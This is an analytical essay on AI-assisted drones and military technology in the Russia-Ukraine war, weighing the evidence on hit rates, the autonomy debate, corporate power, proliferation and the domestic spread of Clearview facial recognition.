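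CSIS reports that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That is roughly consistent with a rise in the hit rate from 12% to 75%, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from similar interviews. None of these figures come from a controlled test that sent similar crews against similar targets, with and without the software, and counted every launch.

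### The argument over letting software choose

Ukraine is fighting a larger country and is short of soldiers. Fedorov told The New York Times that robots and drones should do the fighting whenever possible, because "that is how we save the lives of our soldiers." Walrus pointed out that autonomy could also let one operator direct attacks on several targets at once.

This is a strong argument for taking soldiers off the front but a weaker one for letting software pick targets. The attack at Lyptsi put no infantry at risk, and people controlled every robot. Supporters of autonomy can reply that remote control needs a working link and a live operator, and that Russia attacks both. So the case for lethal autonomy depends heavily on how bad the jamming gets and whether cables or better radios can cope with it. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development",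 2026), Maksym Savanevskyi thinks jamming may lose much of its effect as AI-guided drones spread.

The most immediate objection is that the software makes mistakes. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to notice targets that good pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of Russian tank footage. Missing a tank wastes a drone, but the software can also kill the wrong people by mistaking a civilian car or a friendly vehicle for a target. An expert told GZERO Media that false positives were still "way too high" for Ukraine to allow full autonomy.

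Developers reply that the models are improving quickly and that people also make mistakes, particularly when they are tired or under fire. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that his model could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty and would soon match the best pilots. But a certainty score is the software's own estimate and doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. Even a correct label may not be enough to identify who is inside a vehicle. CSIS describes one Ukrainian system that can recognize civilian cars and minivans, both of which soldiers use. To show that autonomous weapons are safer than pilots, developers would need to compare how often each attacks the wrong thing, which a demonstration on pictures of Russian vehicles can't measure.

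Better accuracy wouldn't solve the separate problem of accountability. If a pilot hits an ambulance, investigators can ask what he saw and why he attacked. If software chose the ambulance, they might hold responsible the commander who launched the drone, the company that trained the model or the official who approved it, and each could blame the others. CSIS adds that such models are hard to understand from the outside, which makes their behavior in combat unpredictable.

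Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told NPR that people have faced this concern since they invented fire and steel, and that "it's the human that decides how to use that tool." He compared his drones to calculators. This is a reasonable defense of the Lupynis in the use NPR observed, because a pilot had picked out the car, but it doesn't work for a weapon that picks its own target.

A person's approval can also become a formality. In a Radio Svoboda article by Martyshchenko, *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), one speaker praises software that can spot a target a kilometer away and draw a square around it when a person might not even see it. If the pilot then presses a button, there is formally still a human in the loop, but a pilot who can't make out what is in the square is mostly trusting the software. So besides whether a person approved the attack, it matters what that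 person could see and whether there was time to say no.

The law settles little of this. CSIS found that Ukraine intends to follow international law, which itself has large gaps on autonomous weapons. The expert who spoke to GZERO Media said that Ukraine had no legislation on the subject, only a white paper from the digital ministry with no legal force. Some Ukrainians doubt that outsiders should be pressing them about it. The government-backed outlet UNITED24, for example, ran an article titled *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Russia is trying to conquer Ukraine, which can fairly argue that restraint may lead to more Ukrainian deaths or to losing the war.

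McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. The GZERO interview suggests that she is right to worry. The expert's reason for keeping people in control was that the software still makes too many mistakes, and that reason weakens as the software improves.

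## What lessons for future wars did the reporting draw, and have they held?

Bergengruen's cover story suggests several lessons for wars beyond Ukraine. Combat testing will change how armies fight, private companies will gain power voters don't control, the new technology will spread, and wartime tools may outlast the war. She mostly lets the people she interviewed argue these points, and events since 2024 have supported some of them more than others.

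### Has combat testing changed war?

Fedorov told Bergengruen that Ukraine was "the best test ground for all the newest tech" because companies could try their products in real conditions. She wrote that this work was speeding up what General Mark Milley, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had called the most significant change in the character of war in recorded history.

In a 2023 speech, Milley attributed the change to precision weapons, robots, AI, quantum computing, and phones and watches that act as sensors, according to Garamone's *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence in New Era*, a Pentagon news article. He expected at least a third of the world's advanced militaries to be robotic within 10 to 15 years, a deadline that is still far off. He mentioned Ukraine mainly as a test of the international order, so his speech is weak evidence for the value of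 testing products there.

For the opposing view, Bergengruen quoted Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who said that "the tech bros" weren't helping much. Her February 2024 article put the quote right after a sentence about Ukraine's stalled counteroffensive and said he had made the remark "in November," which would mean November 2023. Breaking Defense's *LaPlante pokes Silicon Valley ‘tech bros,’ calls for increased munitions production* (2022) shows that he made it a year earlier, when Ukraine had recently been winning and he was arguing about who deserved the credit. His remark therefore can't show that technology had failed to break the later stalemate.

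LaPlante talked mainly about factories. In Acquisition Talk's transcript, *Getting Weapons into Production with USD A&S Bill LaPlante* (2022), he complains that the United States stopped making Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in 2008 and later halted production of HIMARS rocket launchers for several years. He wanted people to ask of any new weapon whether it worked, how many the factory would make, and what each would cost. He also thought it helped if soldiers could learn to use it in a week. LaPlante had an interest in making this case because he wanted Congress to fund large munitions contracts, and one defense analyst told Breaking Defense that LaPlante may have been preparing for a budget fight.

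Cheap drones have since passed LaPlante's test. Ukraine made a few thousand in 2022 and four million in 2025, according to *Partnering with Ukraine* (Jacoby, 2026), a report for the London School of Economics. Jacoby also cites an estimate that air, sea and land drones cause more than 80% of battlefield casualties on both sides. The Pentagon changed its tone as well. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" in a July 2025 memorandum, according to The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here*.

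Much of this effect comes from sending many drones and needs no AI. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that an FPV drone usually has a 10 to 15% chance of success. At that rate, a crew that sends a dozen has a 72 to 86% chance of at least one hit, if the attempts are independent. At $500 each, the dozen would cost $6,000, while Jacoby puts a single HIMARS missile at $150,000. The real odds are probably worse, because one jammer may stop several drones at once, but the crew can afford to try again. AI-enhanced drones made up only about half a percent of the drones Ukraine produced in 2024, so AI guidance can't explain much of what drones had achieved by then.

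The case for AI is stronger in 2026. Schmidt's Hornet drone costs $10,000 to $11,000 and looks for details such as the black license plates on Russian military vehicles, according to The Insider. Its software ranks possible targets, and an operator confirms the choice. The Insider also reports that if a Hornet loses contact, it selects a target and attacks by itself, which would make it a lethal autonomous weapon at that point.

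The front moved in Ukraine's favor while Ukraine was using Hornets against Russian supply lines. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported 130 mid-range drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. That month, Russia lost more territory than it gained for the first time in years. In June, NPR introduced a radio story, Kakissis's *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role* (2026), by saying that Ukraine had "turned the tide."

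The timing fits, but other things changed too. In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a podcast appearance listed by the British defense think tank RUSI, a commentator thought Russian combat units were getting worse. He credited drones with part of Ukraine's improvement but said much more of it came from combining them better with infantry and artillery.

Later events therefore support Fedorov's claim about testing more than the larger claim about AI. Soldiers' feedback helped turn drones from a minor tool into the main cause of casualties. AI has probably made some of those drones deadlier, but nobody has measured how much it has contributed to Ukraine's recent success.

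### Do private companies hold too much power?

Steve Blank, a technology veteran at Stanford, told Bergengruen that the war in Ukraine was the first in which most of the critical technology came from commercial products instead of federally funded laboratories. Bergengruen herself concluded that much of the new power would belong to companies, "not governments accountable to their people."

But the maker of a commercial product has much more leverage when nobody else can quickly supply a replacement. Ukraine has more than 1,000 private arms makers, by Jacoby's count, and hundreds of companies make FPV drones or parts for them, so if one refuses an order, the army can go to another.

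Starlink, owned by Musk's SpaceX, is the clearest example. In September 2022, SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon that it could no longer pay for the service in Ukraine and asked for funding. Musk later said the company had withdrawn the request, but Ukraine's army had learned that its communications could depend on a funding dispute between SpaceX and the Pentagon.

By early 2026 the Russians were using Starlink too. They had begun fitting terminals to their drones at scale, which extended the drones' range and let them threaten Ukrainian supply lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Fedorov needed Musk's cooperation to restrict this use.

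Palantir's position is less clear. It gave Ukraine its software for free, although its earnings data indicated that partner countries had contributed tens of millions to offset the cost. Free software is hard for a country under attack to refuse. It may also get less scrutiny, because legislators have no large bill to question. Palantir could make money elsewhere, and in January 2024 it signed a deal with Israel's Defense Ministry for "war-related missions."

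In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues make the fullest case for Bergengruen's concern. They accept that states have always relied on contractors and that companies such as Lockheed Martin have had shareholders for decades. But they think the new companies differ because they keep control of software that armies use to make decisions. If investors value such a company by its apparent success in war, it may want things that the army doesn't, such as a longer contract or a more flattering account of what its product did.

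The study also questions whether officers can judge products that companies market so heavily, and it notes that Palantir's claims about targeting in Ukraine have little independent verification. It shows dependence better than harm, since it doesn't describe a case in which Palantir overruled Ukrainian officials or withheld software from them.

Karp replies that democracies need the companies. He told Bergengruen he saw a moral imperative to give Western governments the best technology, and he wanted the state and the industry to work more closely together to keep the West ahead of its adversaries. Josh Harris, a Palantir vice president, said that people "take out all the politics" when their survival is at stake.

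This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies should have stayed away. Bienvenue and colleagues themselves write that Ukraine's forces couldn't manage essential intelligence tasks at the start of the invasion, and an elected government asked for help. But it doesn't settle who should control the software afterward. A government can accept help and still insist on guaranteed service, ownership of its data and a way to switch suppliers.

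Ukraine has done some of this by building Delta, its own battlefield network. Bienvenue and colleagues treat Delta as a way for the state to keep some control. Karp has called the Ukrainian targeting system one of the most advanced in the world and said Ukrainians had built most of it. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praised Delta in May 2026 for connecting every drone and sensor in a single network. Bergengruen was right that companies would gain power, and Starlink gave them more of it than her article describes. Delta suggests that a state with enough engineers can regain some of that power.

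### Has the technology spread?

Konaev, the Georgetown researcher, called the prospects for proliferation "crazy" because she doubted that the companies would always share American goals. Bergengruen's examples of proliferation involved countries friendly to the United States. Taiwan, citing Ukraine as a blueprint, had recruited commercial drone makers and aerospace firms to work inside its military. Israel had signed its deal with Palantir.

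Taiwan is the better example because it copied a Ukrainian way of organizing the work. Israel bought from Palantir, an American company that had sold software to armies and spies long before the invasion. The deal suggests Palantir's reputation had improved, but not that Israel was adopting a Ukrainian invention.

Since then European governments have shown more interest. After 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Ukraine agreed to host Polish soldiers for training with its drone units. About a dozen Ukrainian companies have signed agreements to make weapons in Western Europe, alone or with a local partner. Jacoby still called these ventures "small experiments" in April 2026. She also quoted a leading European manufacturer who dismissed Ukrainian drones as the work of housewives with 3D printers.

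The pace of Ukrainian innovation and the way NATO countries buy weapons are better reasons for the slow start than snobbery. Jacoby writes that Ukrainian manufacturers go through four or five innovation cycles a year, so a design may stay current for less than three months. A drone that a foreign army buys in spring could be outdated by summer. To keep up, the army would also need close contact between soldiers and manufacturers like Ukraine's. Ukrainian brigades have their own money for weapons, while in a typical NATO country only the defense ministry can buy them.

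The war in the Persian Gulf in 2026 made foreign governments more interested. Iran launched thousands of cheap Shahed drones at American and regional targets and disrupted oil shipments. Iran designed the Shahed, but Ukraine has had years of practice shooting it down because Russia has long fired it at Ukrainian cities. According to The Insider, Ukraine's air force raised its interception rate for Shaheds from 83% to 91% during Fedorov's six months as defense minister, nearly halving the share that got through.

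Combat data may be easier to transfer than drones. In 2024 Bergengruen reported that Ukraine wanted to preserve its battlefield data for its own defense industry. In March 2026, Fedorov said the Defense Ministry was giving corporate partners access to combat data to train AI models. By May, more than 100 companies were using Brave1 Dataroom, a platform built with Palantir, to train over 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets. In August the ministry said Ukrainian companies had also gained access to Avengers Labs, which holds about 5 million labeled images, mostly from Delta, of tanks, artillery, soldiers and drones.

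Ian Laffey, whose American startup Theseus works on drones, told The New Republic that teaching software to fly an FPV drone into a target takes thousands of hours of footage of drones hitting targets. Armies at peace have no comparable footage.

A model trained on this data to find soldiers in Ukraine could also find soldiers elsewhere, a risk that bears directly on Konaev's warning, so it matters where the company may later sell it. Companies can train models on Avengers Labs without direct access to sensitive information, which should keep the footage safe but doesn't remove this risk.

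Adversaries can also copy technology without a company changing sides. Jacoby writes that Russia can copy most Ukrainian weapons and tactics within months, if not weeks, and that Ukraine does the same to Russia. Russia may even be ahead in using fully autonomous drones. In April 2026, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had probably used one, the V2U, in combat. That goes well beyond what CSIS had found a year earlier. Ukrainian analysts examined intercepted V2Us and found no parts for communicating with an operator, but enough computing power to run AI software that recognizes targets. Russia has kept developing the drone even though it has caused civilian casualties.

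Drones are also spreading beyond armies, to the criminal networks mentioned in Kakissis, Akinwotu and Peralta's *How drones are reshaping modern warfare around the globe* (2026). Konaev was therefore right about proliferation, though so far imitation and cheap parts seem to have contributed more to it than disloyal companies. Proliferation is also a problem for Fedorov's claim that autonomous weapons are "the new nuclear weapon" and will protect the countries that have them. Few countries can build a nuclear bomb, but if autonomous drones become nearly as cheap and easy to copy as FPV drones, a country's enemies will have them too.

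### Will wartime tools outlast the war?

Karp told Bergengruen that Palantir could do things on the battlefield "that we could not do in a domestic context." Her reporting on Clearview AI shows how a tool can start to move from the battlefield to domestic use.

Clearview's software compares a photograph with billions of images the company has collected from the internet, then links to pages that may give the person's name and hometown. Bergengruen reported that by November 2023, more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies were using it and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. Prosecutors also used it to find 198 Ukrainian children Russia had taken and to name more than 70 members of a militia that had helped Russia occupy Crimea.

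These numbers come from Ukrainian officials, and the largest, 230,000 identifications, deserves some caution. Clearview counted at least 350,000 Ukrainian searches by then, so officials would have identified about two Russians for every three searches. That is a very high rate, especially since they also used the software to check people at roadblocks and help citizens who had lost their documents. Clearview says the software is 99.85% accurate. Even at that rate, about 345 of the identifications would be wrong, and Ukraine was using some of the matches to publish the names of dead soldiers for their families to find.

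Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, argued that people understand facial recognition when their own life or a relative's is at risk. He told The Record that the company gives access to "the right people" and keeps it from the Russians. The cases of missing children strongly support his argument. But his assurance leaves an important safeguard, the choice of who gets access, to the company's judgment, and it doesn't limit what those users may search for.

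By 2023 Ukrainian officials were already using Clearview to search for more than soldiers. An official at Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation said that it had helped identify drug dealers and had become "an integral part of our work." That April, Fedorov had suggested using it in customs and banking too. Tetiana Avdieieva, the human-rights lawyer in Kyiv, feared that the authorities could one day turn such services against activists. Privacy advocates complained that officials wouldn't say how long they kept the data. Juan Espindola, the researcher in Mexico, doubted that the emergency would ever officially end, since a government can cite the threat of another invasion long after this one ends.

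So the tool had spread beyond the war while the war continued, which supports half of the critics' prediction. The other half is undecided because the fighting continues. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's drone forces that they hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026. Peace talks were again under discussion that month, but a Ukrainian drone commander thought the battlefield would decide Ukraine's negotiating position (Mukhina, *This will be the Kremlin’s sixteenth deadline*, 2026).

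Pressure from the European Union might make the agencies give up Clearview, though peace alone wouldn't. Ukraine wants to join the EU, and several member states have declared the company's practices illegal. Ukrainian civil-society groups have already warned that using Clearview could hurt the country's application.
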